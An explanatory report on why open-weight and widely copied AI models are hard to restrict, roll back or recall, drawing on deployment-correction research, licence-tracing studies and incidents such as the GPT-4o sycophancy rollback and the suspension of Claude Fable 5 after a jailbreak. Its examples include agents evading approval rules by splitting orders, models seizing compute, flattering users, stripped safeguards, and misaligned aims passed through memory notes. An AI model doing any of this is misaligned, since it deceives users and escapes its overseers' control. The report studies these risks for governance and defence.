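# Limits of rollback and restriction for open-weight and widely diffused AI models

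## What do restriction and rollback involve, and who can carry them out?

Restriction and rollback are two ways to correct an AI model that people are already using. Restricting a model means leaving it running but limiting what it may do or who may use it, for example by filtering certain answers or barring certain users. Rolling it back means replacing the current version with an earlier one. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic can do both because they run their models on servers they own or rent. Other developers publish their models as files that anyone can download. Each person who has the files then decides which version to run, for what purpose and with which safeguards. The developer can still announce a correction but cannot make anyone apply it.

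Those files contain the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. To generate text, software converts the user's words into numbers, combines them with the weights through billions of multiplications and additions, and calculates a probability for every word or word fragment that might come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The weights encode the model's skills and any trained tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

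Users reach a hosted model through the servers of its developer or of a contracted provider, without receiving the weights. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. People often call such models open source, although most of these releases leave out the training data and the training process, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. Their framework comes from Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes weights itself. It treats the irreversibility of release as a defining feature of the subject, since a developer can publish a hosted model's weights at any time but can never withdraw them afterwards.

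### The same request, hosted and local

Suppose a programmer asks a hosted model to find the security flaws in a piece of software. The host's servers receive the request with an account name or key and check that the account is in good standing and within its quota. They then place the developer's standing instructions, known as the system prompt, ahead of the programmer's words. A classifier, a smaller AI system that screens traffic, may flag the request as dangerous and stop it. Otherwise the server runs the weights, screens the answer, sends it back and keeps a record for some period. The developer can change any of these steps within hours, for every user at once.

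Now the programmer downloads an open-weight model from a distribution platform such as Hugging Face and asks that copy the same question. The model runs on a machine the programmer controls, using freely available software. In this arrangement, called local deployment, there is no account to suspend, and the developer never learns that the programmer asked. The programmer writes the system prompt and decides whether to install a filter. The only protection that comes with the files is in the weights, perhaps a tendency to refuse certain requests. If the developer later finds a fault, it can publish a better version, but the programmer doesn't have to use it.

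Tse and colleagues note that the largest open-weight models take substantial computing power and expertise to run, so few people will run one at home. Many users instead reach them through a company that runs the weights and sells access. That company has accounts, filters and logs, and can restrict its customers much as OpenAI can. But it can apply these controls only on its own servers.

With the files, the programmer can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further, usually on a much smaller dataset. A firm might do this to teach the model its own programming conventions. (Some hosts also sell fine-tuning as a service, but they can inspect the data and limit or end the service.) Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards. Tse and colleagues report that a small number of harmful training examples can undo a model's safety training. Fine-tuning produces a derivative, a modified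 model that its maker can publish in turn.

The faults that need correcting can come from the user or from the model. In misuse, the model does what the user wants, and the user wants something harmful. For example, someone asking about security flaws may be planning to extort the hospital that runs the software. In misalignment, the model pursues aims or behaves in ways that neither its developer nor its users intended. An honest programmer might ask for a list of flaws, and the model, which has access to tools, breaks into a second machine to get more computing power for the job. Barring the user helps in the first case, at least until he opens another account, but achieves very little in the second, because every other user is relying on the same weights.

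### The range of corrections

In 2023, most work on severe AI risk concerned tests before release, and little dealt with what a developer should do when those tests had missed something. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) tried to fill this gap in *Deployment corrections*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They drew on how cybersecurity teams respond to incidents and proposed tools that a developer could combine according to the threat. Most are graded interventions, meaning measures short of a full shutdown.

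The mildest measures limit who may use the model. A developer can keep a blocklist of people or groups it refuses, or an allowlist of those it admits. In an emergency, an allowlist lets the developer cut off the general public and still serve an energy company or an ambulance service. Other measures limit volume, such as the number of prompts per hour, the number of users, or the number of applications that other firms may build on the model. In one of the paper's invented scenarios, changing a volume limit changes what the model can be used for. A company raises its hourly limit, agents that used to stall after a few minutes start to work properly, and somebody uses them to run a campaign to destabilise a small country's government. The company then restores the old limit for everyone except customers whose work is critical to safety.

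A developer can also take away functions. It can shorten the context window (the amount of text the model can take into account at once) or reset long sessions. It can stop users from fine-tuning the model, filter out answers that look like malware or viral genomes, limit how far the model may act on its own, or try to train a dangerous skill out of it. It can also restrict uses by forbidding high-stakes applications, offering only a narrower version suited to one task, or cutting the model off from the web and other software. Shutdown can range from pulling the model off the market to destroying the data and hardware behind it, possibly with a ban on its return until independent reviewers approve.

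Rollback has no separate row in this scheme, but it appears as a fallback for customers who lose access to a model. If someone used a model to design a dangerous pathogen, for instance, O'Brien and colleagues would have the developer keep the current version for a few safety-critical customers and return everyone else to the previous generation until it had fixed the problem. That works only if the previous generation lacks the fault, which is uncertain in another of their scenarios. In that scenario, a user asks a hosted model with internet access to develop a universal antiviral. To get more computing power, the model hijacks requests that other customers are sending to other copies of it. About 15% of answers, and later 30%, are unrelated to the question. An automatic trigger cuts off all but a short list of essential customers, who continue to receive unrelated answers. The security team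 then shuts the model down and declines to restore any earlier version until it has checked whether that version could do the same.

Each measure depends on some control that the developer holds, and publication of the weights removes nearly all of them.

| Measure | Control it needs | Does the control survive publication of the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking or admitting particular users | Accounts, and a way to tell who is behind them | No. Anyone with the files can run them without an account. |
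| Limits on volume | Accounts and a count of requests on the server | No. The only limit is the user's own hardware. |
| Filters on requests and answers | Filters between the user and the model | No. The developer can publish a filter too, but users choose whether to run it. |
| Shorter context, limits on tools or autonomy | Server settings and the software around the model | No. Users choose their own settings and tools. |
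| Training a dangerous skill out of the model | The weights, and the choice of version | In part. Training before release travels with the files, though users may undo it. Later training reaches only those who install the new version. |
| Bans on particular uses | Terms of use, with accounts and logs to detect breaches | The terms survive. The accounts and logs do not. |
| Rollback | An earlier version, and the choice of version | No. Each user chooses the version. |
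| Shutdown | The servers | No. The developer can switch off its own servers and stop supplying the files, but existing copies still run. |

A developer that publishes a model's weights and also sells access through its own servers keeps all these controls over the access it sells, but a user it bars from that service can download the model instead.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge this limit. In their abstract, they exclude open models, naming BLOOM and Llama 2, because they consider the restrictions largely unenforceable for them. Their first recommendation, which they call a prerequisite for everything else, is that developers of the most capable models keep control of access. This includes contractually requiring business partners who hold a copy of the weights to follow the developer's corrections. They also ask policymakers to explore whether the law could require such control for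 high-risk models. Theft of the weights would defeat this control, just as publication does. They see good reasons to give outsiders more than superficial access, and suggest that developers look for other ways to provide such access. For a company that plans to publish its weights, the first recommendation amounts to advice against doing so, and the paper offers little else beyond an appendix on what cloud providers could do.

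A developer that keeps control of a model may still choose not to correct it. A correction can break products that other firms have built on the model and drive those firms to a competitor, and the decision gets harder as more firms build on it. O'Brien and colleagues point to two early withdrawals that were easy by comparison. Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of its toxic output, and Meta took down its science model Galactica after three days because it made things up. Neither had been available long enough for much to depend on it.

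### GPT-4o, April 2025

By the spring of 2025, ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of the company's two accounts of an update it had to reverse. The fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes what happened almost day by day.

The update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, began to reach users on Thursday 24 April and had reached all of them by Friday. It made the model sycophantic, so that it flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. OpenAI traced this to the last stage of training, in which a set of reward signals scores the model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The company had added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and people tend to reward agreement. OpenAI's early assessment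 was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

This was mild misalignment, and the company's checks did not stop it. Standard tests looked good, and a small trial group of users liked the new version. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with misuse by malicious users. OpenAI gave more weight to the test and trial results than to the expert testers' concerns, and later called this the wrong decision.

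The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, which quickly removed much of the flattery. On Monday it began a full return to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults. Users did not have to install anything or even know about the problem, and they could not choose to stay on the flattering version.

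With an open-weight model, the developer could only have requested both steps, by publishing a new system prompt and recommending an older set of weights. Tse and colleagues likewise write that a host can roll out a fix to everyone, while updates to open weights work only if those who build on them choose to adopt them. Even for a host, rollback changes only the model's future behavior. It could not take back the advice that GPT-4o had given over the weekend. This limit matters more when the model is an agent that can act through other software.

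### Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026

OpenAI chose when and how to make its correction, whereas Anthropic had hours to comply with a government order in June 2026. The events that followed the order are a good test of how precisely a host can target its controls.

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June, are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which had fewer, only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government then learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. The jailbreak led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could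 exploit the flaw.

At 1 pm Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, the government telephoned Anthropic and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The formal directive, which relied on export control powers, arrived at 5:21 pm, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). By about 10 pm, users had lost access to Fable 5.

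Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether any of this was necessary. Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was narrow and exposed no capabilities that other models lacked. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. Officials were not persuaded and maintained that the jailbreak unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities (Fortune, 2026). Most of the public technical detail comes from Anthropic, which says the government's letter gave no specifics.

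The directive barred only foreign nationals from using the models, wherever they were. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported that this included people living in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. In the terms of O'Brien and colleagues, this was a limit on users, one of the mildest measures available. But a host can sort its users only by what it knows about them. An account may reveal an email address, a payment card and the rough location of a connection, none of which establishes citizenship. Blocking by country, as OpenAI had once done with Italy, would not have worked either, because the order also covered foreigners in the United States. The order took effect at once and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off all customers, the only measure sure to exclude every foreign national.

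O'Brien and colleagues anticipated this difficulty in a footnote. They wrote that paying customers are fairly easy to identify and group, but that reaching people who use a model through another company's application is harder and may require identity checks and data-sharing agreements. Some users of the suspended models did reach them through other companies. Amazon Web Services, which offered the models on its own cloud, told customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions, according to IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). Pulsetic's *Notion Status · History · Incident #4596* (2026) records that Notion, a maker of workplace software, disabled Fable 5 in its product and switched customers' custom agents to the older Claude Opus 4.8. O'Brien and colleagues had recommended this kind of fallback, which was possible because the order did not cover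 Anthropic's other models. The suspension was thorough, even across companies, but far broader than the order's terms. Hosting the models let Anthropic stop them everywhere within an evening, but did not provide the records it needed to stop them only for certain people.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a selected group of users. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the group at more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. An allowlist is much easier for a host to enforce than a ban on a nationality, because the host needs to identify only the users it admits. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and general access to Fable 5 resumed on 1 July, nineteen days after the shutdown.

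Fable 5 came back with one more restriction, a new classifier that Anthropic had trained to recognise the technique in the Amazon report. According to the company, it blocks that technique in over 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, the system tells the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. This control is much more precise than a shutdown, but Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to stop some requests that are probably harmless, as a margin of safety. It acknowledged that the new one would flag harmless work more often during routine coding and debugging. Users noticed within days, and *Fable's Return and Fallout*, a timeline from the education company DeepLearning.AI, records complaints about tighter limits on coding tasks and blocked answers to basic questions in biology. Anthropic said it would try to distinguish misuse from legitimate requests more accurately over the following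 weeks. It can do that because it still runs the model and can see which requests the classifier stops.

Developers that publish weights have no such second attempt, and much of the existing guidance on AI risk does not account for this. Concordia AI had earlier written a general framework for managing the risks of advanced models with the Shanghai AI Laboratory. When it reviewed those protocols with Z.AI for the November 2026 framework on open weights, it found that many of them assume the developer still controls deployment. For example, the measures for models of intermediate risk rely on verifying users' identities, restricting the model's inputs and outputs, and overseeing where and how people deploy it. Tse and colleagues concluded that many of the protocols depend on the developer being able to gate access, monitor use or roll back a release, and that publishing the weights removes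 this ability and leaves oversight and mitigation to whoever uses the model next.

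## What happens to copies and modified versions after weights are published?

A developer can withdraw a published model, which means it stops supplying it, by deleting the files from its Hugging Face page and closing any service of its own. Recall would mean getting the copies that other people already hold returned, deleted or disabled, and the developer has no technical way to do that. The files run just as well on a machine with no internet connection. Unlike a carmaker recalling a faulty car, the developer usually can't look up who has a copy, because it has only a count of downloads.

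NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, likewise concluded in its 2024 report on widely available weights that developers cannot rescind access, and that people who have downloaded a model can still share it after a distribution platform removes it. One way to share it is BitTorrent, which lets users' computers send pieces of a file directly to one another, so there is no central server to shut down. The French company Mistral AI used BitTorrent to publish its Mixtral 8x7B model in December 2023.

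Meta had run into the problem earlier that year with LLaMA, a language model it had not meant to publish. In February 2023 it began giving the weights to researchers who applied for them, under a licence that ruled out commercial use. About a week later someone posted the files as a BitTorrent download, and on 8 March James Vincent reported in The Verge that the model had leaked. Meta could not get the files back, even though it knew whom it had approved and had a licence to enforce, which is more than the publisher of an open-weight model normally has.

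In a more recent case, OpenAI deliberately published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b on 5 August 2025, which Fortune (2025) described as its first open-weight release since GPT-2. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts gpt-oss-120b with the GPT-4o update that OpenAI rolled back. OpenAI could not have reversed the release of gpt-oss-120b, which had more than 3 million monthly downloads from Hugging Face when the paper was written. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), a survey of how people adopt open language models, counted 37.8 million total downloads of the model by 23 May 2026, an average of just under 4 million a month since release.

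Hugging Face counts any request to the servers that hold a model's files, as Lambert and Brand explain, so 37.8 million is not the number of copies that exist. Automated software tests may download the same model repeatedly and add to the total each time. A company that downloads the model once and copies it to hundreds of its own machines adds only one. The total also excludes downloads from other platforms, such as ModelScope. The number of copies could therefore be far lower or, conceivably, higher, and nobody has the list of holders that a recall would have to start from.

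### Copying and deleting

A published model can reach a private server through copies and modified versions that other people upload. Inkling, a model from the American company Thinking Machines, has 975 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights). Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* (2026), the platform's announcement of 15 July, lists two official versions, one that stores each parameter in 16 bits and one that uses 4. Quantisation, which reduces the number of bits, makes a model smaller and easier to run but somewhat less accurate. Unsloth, a company that specialises in quantisation, made a version of Inkling with about 1 bit per parameter. It is 86% smaller and keeps about 74% of the original's accuracy on one measure. Hugging Face's *inkling NVFP4* is a copy of the official 4-bit version under another account. If Thinking Machines deleted its own page,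 the Unsloth version and the copy would stay up until their uploaders or the platform removed them.

Third parties' versions can account for a large share of a model's spread. In an early count on Hugging Face, OpenAI's own upload of gpt-oss-20b had 2 million downloads, and three repackaged versions from LM Studio and Unsloth together had nearly 1.5 million. Third parties also modify each other's versions. Without OpenAI's involvement, LM Studio compressed gpt-oss-120b and a user then converted that version to another file format. The user uploaded the result to Hugging Face, where it had 479 downloads in a month.

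Making another copy takes very little time. At 4 bits per parameter, a model with 975 billion parameters takes up about 488 gigabytes (GB), which fits on a single ordinary disk. Transferring it over a connection that carries 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second takes about 65 minutes. The real file is somewhat larger because the format also stores scaling factors. Kimi K3, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion parameters whose files Willison (2026) measured at 1.56 terabytes, would take about three and a half hours at the same speed.

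Running the model is much harder. According to Hugging Face, the 4-bit Inkling needs about 600 GB of graphics memory, which means at least four of Nvidia's newest data-centre processors or eight older ones. But someone who cannot afford those today can keep the file on a disk until hardware gets cheaper or somebody produces a smaller version.

Deletion is much less likely to succeed. Suppose 1,000 people each hold a copy, the developer asks them all to delete it, and each does so with probability 0.99, independently of the others. Even with such extraordinary compliance, the chance that every copy disappears is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000, and ten copies survive on average. If the probability were 0.999, at least one copy would still survive in about 63% of cases.

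Real holders don't decide independently. If one cloud company stores most of the copies, it could remove them together, which would improve the odds of complete deletion. But people who want the model for something harmful have the most reason to ignore a deletion request, and a handful of them would make complete deletion practically impossible. Surviving copies can also multiply. If every holder passes on one copy every 65 minutes, a single file becomes 1,024 after ten rounds, in just under eleven hours.

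### Survival and use

A surviving copy may matter very little if hardly anyone uses it. Withdrawing a model cannot stop copies from surviving, but it can reduce their use, because most people find a model through a platform, install it with software that fetches it from there, or reach it through a host. Downloads are very uneven even among models that have not been withdrawn. Hugging Face (2026) reports that about half of its more than 2 million public models have fewer than 200 downloads each, while the top 200 account for 49.6% of all downloads. GitHub, the software-sharing site, argued in its comments to NTIA that most of what people post online stays obscure, so wide availability depends a good deal on the platforms that help others find it.

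Withdrawal should affect the use of very large models more, since few people can run them at home. NTIA notes that large or heavily used models are more likely to depend on commercial data centres, which makes legal measures such as takedown requests more effective against them. Hosts also drop models by choice. Doubleword's *Inkling-NVFP4* page states that the company stopped serving Inkling on 30 October 2026, three and a half months after the model's release, and refers customers to another model. Customers lost access through that service, but anyone running the files themselves was unaffected.

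Use of a model through hosting services can fall much faster than its use as a base for modified versions, as happened with Meta's Llama models, the successors to the one that leaked. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many hosts, Llama's share of the text that open models processed fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August, according to Lambert and Brand. (OpenRouter supplied figures only for each month's top ten models, so "zero" may hide some use.) Yet in February 2026 about 11% of new derivatives on Hugging Face were still based on Llama. Customers of hosts had moved to newer models even though nobody had withdrawn Llama, while people who downloaded and modified weights kept using the old ones.

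How much harm a fall in use prevents depends on the model's fault. If the model gives bad medical advice, the harm grows roughly with the number of people who ask it, so a withdrawal that cuts use by 90% prevents most of it. But if the model can help someone build a biological weapon, one remaining copy may be enough, and a person planning this has good reason to avoid public hosts anyway.

### Who adopts a corrected version?

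Developers correct open-weight models after release. The file history of OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b* on Hugging Face includes a change labelled as cleanups and "latest fixes" to the chat template, the file that arranges a conversation into the format the model expects. Anyone who downloads the model now gets the new template. Those who downloaded it earlier have to download it again to get the change, and a repackaged copy keeps the old template until its maker updates it.

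Direct measurements of how many users adopt a corrected model are scarce, but download counts give some indication. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 and an improved version, R1-0528, that May. A year later, Lambert and Brand counted 24.8 million lifetime downloads for the original and 8.8 million for the update. For Mistral's 7B Instruct model, version 0.2 had 58.7 million and version 0.3 had 31.3 million. These totals suggest that an update often fails to displace its predecessor. They cannot prove that people preferred the old version after the new one came out, because the older versions had a head start and the totals do not show when the downloads happened.

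The evidence on timing is better for Llama. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models*, Lambert's review of 2025, found that Llama models were still by far the most downloaded Western models in the last months of that year, although Meta no longer updated or supported them. Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025) count more than 500 million downloads in 2025 for Llama 3.1 and 3.2, both from 2024. This is hard to reconcile with Lambert and Brand's count of 476 million for the entire Llama family up to March 2026. The two teams count differently, and Lambert and Brand track a selected list of models and remove suspicious spikes from the older data. In both counts, Llama remains among the most popular model families.

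Users have more urgent reason to install security patches for AI software than they had to install any of these updates. *Ollama in the Wild* (2026) tracked internet-exposed servers running Ollama, a popular program for local deployment, over the year to mid-February 2026. From October 2025 onward, version 0.1.33 ranked second or third among all versions each month, although it dates from 2024 and predates the fix for a serious flaw known as Probllama. People who leave such a server open to the internet are probably more careless than average, so the result may exaggerate the problem. But *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) found something similar for Keras, a widely used machine-learning library. After a release with critical security patches, versions from 2023 still had far more downloads than most of the newer ones. The paper presents this as a sign of inertia,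 not as rigorous proof.

Users can have sensible reasons to delay adopting a corrected version. The new version may break software that works, and a hospital or bank may have to repeat months of tests before switching. Other users may never hear that a correction exists.

### Flaws and safeguards in derivatives

Many of the models people download are modified versions of other models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of the Hugging Face ecosystem, found that fine-tuned models account for 21% of downloads, models with further general training for 16% and quantised models for 4%. Another 7% go to models at least two steps removed from the original.

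A derivative inherits its parent's flaws because it starts from its parent's weights. Tse and colleagues warn that when a few base models underlie a large share of applications, the same bias or weakness can cause failures in many places at once. If the developer publishes repaired weights, existing derivatives do not change. Someone who fine-tuned the faulty version has to repeat the work on the repaired one, test the result and publish it, and then users have to install it. If, for illustration, half of the people at each stage did their part, the repair would reach one in eight users of a derivative of a derivative, because two modifiers and then the user would each have to act.

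What a derivative inherits also depends on how its maker changed it. Quantisation is meant to preserve the model's behaviour, whereas fine-tuning is meant to change it and may remove a flaw, leave it in place or add a new one. A developer that finds a flaw in its model therefore cannot tell which derivatives share it without testing them, and may not know that most of them exist.

Training to refuse dangerous requests is especially fragile. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards. Only one person needs the skill to do this, because once they publish the modified model, others can download it. Tse and colleagues describe findings that fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets can also erode a model's safety training. A firm that fine-tunes a model on its own programming conventions may therefore make the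 model less cautious without intending to, and will not notice unless it repeats the safety tests. Researchers are working on safeguards meant to survive such changes, but Casper and colleagues think that enough fine-tuning can undo any of them, so the practical aim is to make removing them laborious.

### Conditions of use

Some developers also attach conditions to their weights, such as a ban on using the model to conduct surveillance or write malware. These conditions have no technical effect. At best, honest users learn what the developer objects to, and the developer has grounds to sue violators.

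*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the documentation of the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026 and found that only 106 (21.2%) cited an acceptable use policy. Alibaba had written such a policy for its Qwen models, which made up 19.2% of the sample, but neither their documentation nor their licences mentioned it.

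Chae and colleagues also doubt that these policies bind anyone unless they form part of a licence. People can often download a model without agreeing to anything, and American courts have generally been sceptical of terms that a website merely links to. Many models are released under standard open-source licences such as Apache 2.0, which grant broad rights that conflict with a separate ban on certain uses. These licences rest on copyright, and it is unsettled whether copyright covers weights. Even if the restrictions were enforceable, a developer would still have to find out who was breaking them.

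When developers do attach conditions to a model, those conditions tend to disappear from its derivatives. The largest study of this is *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026). In October 2025 the researchers collected the public records of 2,142,823 models on Hugging Face. They used tags, descriptions and page names to reconstruct 1,033,781 links between a parent model and a derivative. They then used a program to search each licence for bans on harmful uses. When they checked it against 200 licences that a human and a language model had classified, 96% of the bans it reported were real, and it found 91% of the actual bans.

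Xu and colleagues then took the 1,916 models that carried such a ban and had no parent model, and followed their descendants for up to ten generations, 133,812 models in all. The share that still visibly carried a ban fell with a half-life of 1.31 generations, so each generation lost about 41% of what remained.

Xu and colleagues also asked, more broadly, whether an outsider could tell from public records if any conditions applied to a model. They counted a model as undecidable if its own licence information was missing, if an ancestor's was, or if it merged parents with conflicting terms that the records could not reconcile. After one step, only 38% of models were decidable. The share rose above half at times over the next three steps, then fell to 26% at step six and 9% at step seven. They set the limit of useful oversight, which they call the governance horizon, at the point where fewer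 than 20% of models are decidable, which is seven steps. With a threshold of 10% the horizon stays at seven steps, and with 30% it moves to six.

The loss at the first step affects many more people than the loss at the seventh generation, because few downloads go to models even two steps from the original.

To see whether all open sharing has this effect, Xu and colleagues looked at PyPI, the main collection of Python software packages. They started from packages under the GPL, a licence that requires derived software to keep the same terms, and scored the strictness of the licences further down the chain. The average fell from 1.00 to 0.53 after one step and 0.42 after two, then levelled off between 0.30 and 0.42. Their explanation is that a software package lists its dependencies in machine-readable form, so anyone can trace the terms back, whereas a derivative model contains altered weights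 and its licence field stays empty unless somebody fills it in. This is plausible, but the comparison is loose because the GPL governs how people share software, not what they use it for.

Xu and colleagues also simulated rules that platforms could enforce. Requiring derivatives to inherit their parents' terms did not move the horizon when platforms enforced the rule for fewer than half of the models with missing information, because many of these models have no ancestor with clear terms. Requiring every model to declare its terms, with restrictive terms as the default, worked better, and at 75% enforcement it moved the horizon to about 20 steps on average.

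In *Don't Trust the Label*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026) traced licences along 232,270 chains, each running from a dataset on Hugging Face through a model to an application on GitHub. Licences written for AI, which often ban particular uses, were kept in only 4.2% of the steps from model to application. Permissive licences, which impose almost no conditions, were kept through the whole chain 95.1% of the time. StarCoder, a model that writes code, has a licence that bans particular uses. Of the 321 applications built on it that declared a licence, 314 had dropped those bans.

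Both studies measure licence labels, and an application's author can put a permissive licence on their own code while the model inside it remains under its original terms. Xu and colleagues stress that an obligation still applies when the records no longer mention it. But without that record, an honest user may never learn of a ban, and a developer or regulator cannot find breaches by reading licences. Developers sometimes also fail to mention the parent model. *Output derivatives clause* (Duan, 2026), a post to a mailing list that reviews open-source licences, gives the example of the software company Cursor, which built its Composer 2 model on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 without disclosing it.

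### Distillation

Abilities can also spread without anyone copying weights. In distillation, a developer records a teacher model's answers to many questions and trains a student model to produce similar ones. The student has its own weights and may be much smaller. A hosted model's abilities can therefore pass in part to models its developer does not control, even if that developer never publishes or loses the weights.

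DeepSeek openly used the method on its own R1, which has 671 billion parameters. It trained smaller Qwen and Llama models on R1's answers and published the resulting models. One of them, with 32 billion parameters, had 24.7 million downloads in Lambert and Brand's count, almost exactly as many as R1. Someone who wanted to withdraw R1 would therefore also have to deal with this smaller model, which runs on far cheaper hardware.

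R1 is an open-weight model, so anyone could study it in other ways too. The developer of a hosted model can at least watch for accounts that collect answers in bulk and close them, but it can't recover the answers they have already collected. Duan mentions that OpenAI and Anthropic have raised concerns about distillation.

A distilled student model is an imperfect copy of its teacher because it learns mainly what the recorded answers cover. Its developer also needs enough computing power to train it. If the teacher had a fault when it gave the answers, the student may learn that fault, and rolling back the teacher afterwards does not change the student. For example, a model trained on GPT-4o's answers from the weekend in April 2025 when it was overly flattering could have remained so long after OpenAI removed the behavior from ChatGPT.

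The records are of little help here either. Chae and colleagues found that developers rarely disclose in any standard form that they trained a model on the output of another model, known as the teacher. Users then cannot tell whether the model's refusal behaviour came from a teacher, or whether a newly discovered fault in the teacher might affect them. Duan's draft licence would require a notice on any model distilled from one it covers, but that notice, like the bans that Xu and colleagues traced, would last only as long as each new developer chose to repeat it.

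## What does rollback leave behind when the model is an agent?

Rolling back GPT-4o could not undo the advice it had already given, and an agent can leave much more behind. An agent is a model connected to tools and software that let it pursue a task over many steps. By the time its developer discovers a fault, the agent may have changed files, spent money and assigned work to other agents.

Suppose a furniture maker uses an agent to buy timber, fittings and freight. The agent reads the stock records, emails suppliers and signs orders, and the firm has told it to get a manager's approval for any order above €10,000. After 40 days the developer announces that the current version of the model tends to work around approval rules that slow it down, and returns all its customers to the previous version. The firm checks its records and finds that the agent split nine large purchases into 22 orders,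 each just below the limit. On day 12 the agent saved a note that large orders go through faster when split. It also assigned a second agent to reorder timber every week, and booked lorries through a haulage company's agent.

The developer's rollback changes only the model's weights. The firm now has to check those weights and also the instructions and software around them, the agent's persistent memory (records it keeps outside the weights and rereads in later sessions), its credentials, and its effects on the outside world.

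| Layer | In the furniture maker's case | After the developer's rollback | Who controls it if a provider hosts the agent | Who controls it if the firm runs everything itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The version that works around approval rules | The previous version | The developer or host | The firm, which decides whether to change versions |
| Instructions and surrounding software | The €10,000 rule, the links to email and stock records, a daily schedule | Unchanged unless someone edits them | The host and the firm, each for its own part | The firm |
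| Persistent memory | 40 days of notes, including the one from day 12 | Unchanged | The host stores it, and the firm can usually edit it | The firm |
| Credentials | Logins for email, supplier sites and payments | Valid until they expire or someone revokes them | The firm and the services that issued them | The firm and the services that issued them |
| Effects on the outside world | Signed orders, payments, bookings, delegated work | Unchanged | The firm, together with suppliers, banks and hauliers | The firm, together with suppliers, banks and hauliers |

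The rollback does reduce the model's own tendency to split large purchases. The restored model may do other parts of the job worse, since the firm wrote its instructions for the newer version. If the firm runs the weights itself, the rollback takes effect only when somebody there installs the older version. Many agents fall between the two arrangements in the table, with the software and memory on the user's computer and the weights on a developer's server. The developer can then change the model but cannot see most of the rest.

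### What the restored model reads

When the restored model starts work on day 41, the software loads the saved notes into its context along with the firm's instructions and the day's task. The note from day 12 looks like any other record of the company's experience, and the model is unlikely to check it. *AgentCanary* (2026), a security evaluation that planted risks in agents' memories, found that many agents appear to rely on whatever they retrieve from memory without rechecking it.

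Das, Tay and colleagues (2026) tested a situation very close to this one in *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*. In a first session, a system prompt gave a model a harmful or unwanted aim. The model lacked the tool or permission to carry it out, but it could write to memory. In a second session, a model with a neutral prompt received that memory and an unrelated task, and it was able to carry out the aim. Across 20 scenarios, the first model saved the aim and the second acted on it in 58% of runs when the first prompt stated the aim outright, and in 18% when it described only what the agent valued. This never happened when both sessions had neutral prompts.

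In most of these runs, the same model ran both sessions. When the researchers used a different model in the second session, as a rollback or upgrade would, the saved aim had the same or a stronger effect in half of the pairings. In one scenario that involved destroying a colleague's work, GPT-5.6 Sol acted on its own notes in two of eight runs and on notes from the weaker Gemini 3.6 Flash in eight of eight.

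The old aim did not reliably fade with time either. The researchers ran up to 100 unrelated sessions between the note and the test for each of ten combinations of model and scenario. In eight of these combinations, the agent wrote many new notes during those sessions, and in five of those eight the old aim stayed almost as effective as at the start. It faded in the three most harmful scenarios, in two of them after the agent had flagged the note as suspicious in a later session.

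Das and colleagues searched automatically for prompts that produced this behaviour, so the percentages don't estimate how often a misaligned model would do it by itself. The results still show that a sound model can carry out a faulty model's plan, so a rollback of the weights is incomplete.

An obvious precaution is to screen notes before saving them. When Das and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 read each note, success fell from 48% to 14% of runs in the clearly harmful scenarios, but only from 68% to 40% in those where the action was merely unwanted. Notes of the second kind can pass for ordinary working practice, as the furniture maker's would. Removing the memory tool still left success at 11% in a matched comparison, because agents wrote their aims into ordinary files, such as handover documents, which later sessions sometimes opened. The firm would therefore have to search its shared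 folders as well.

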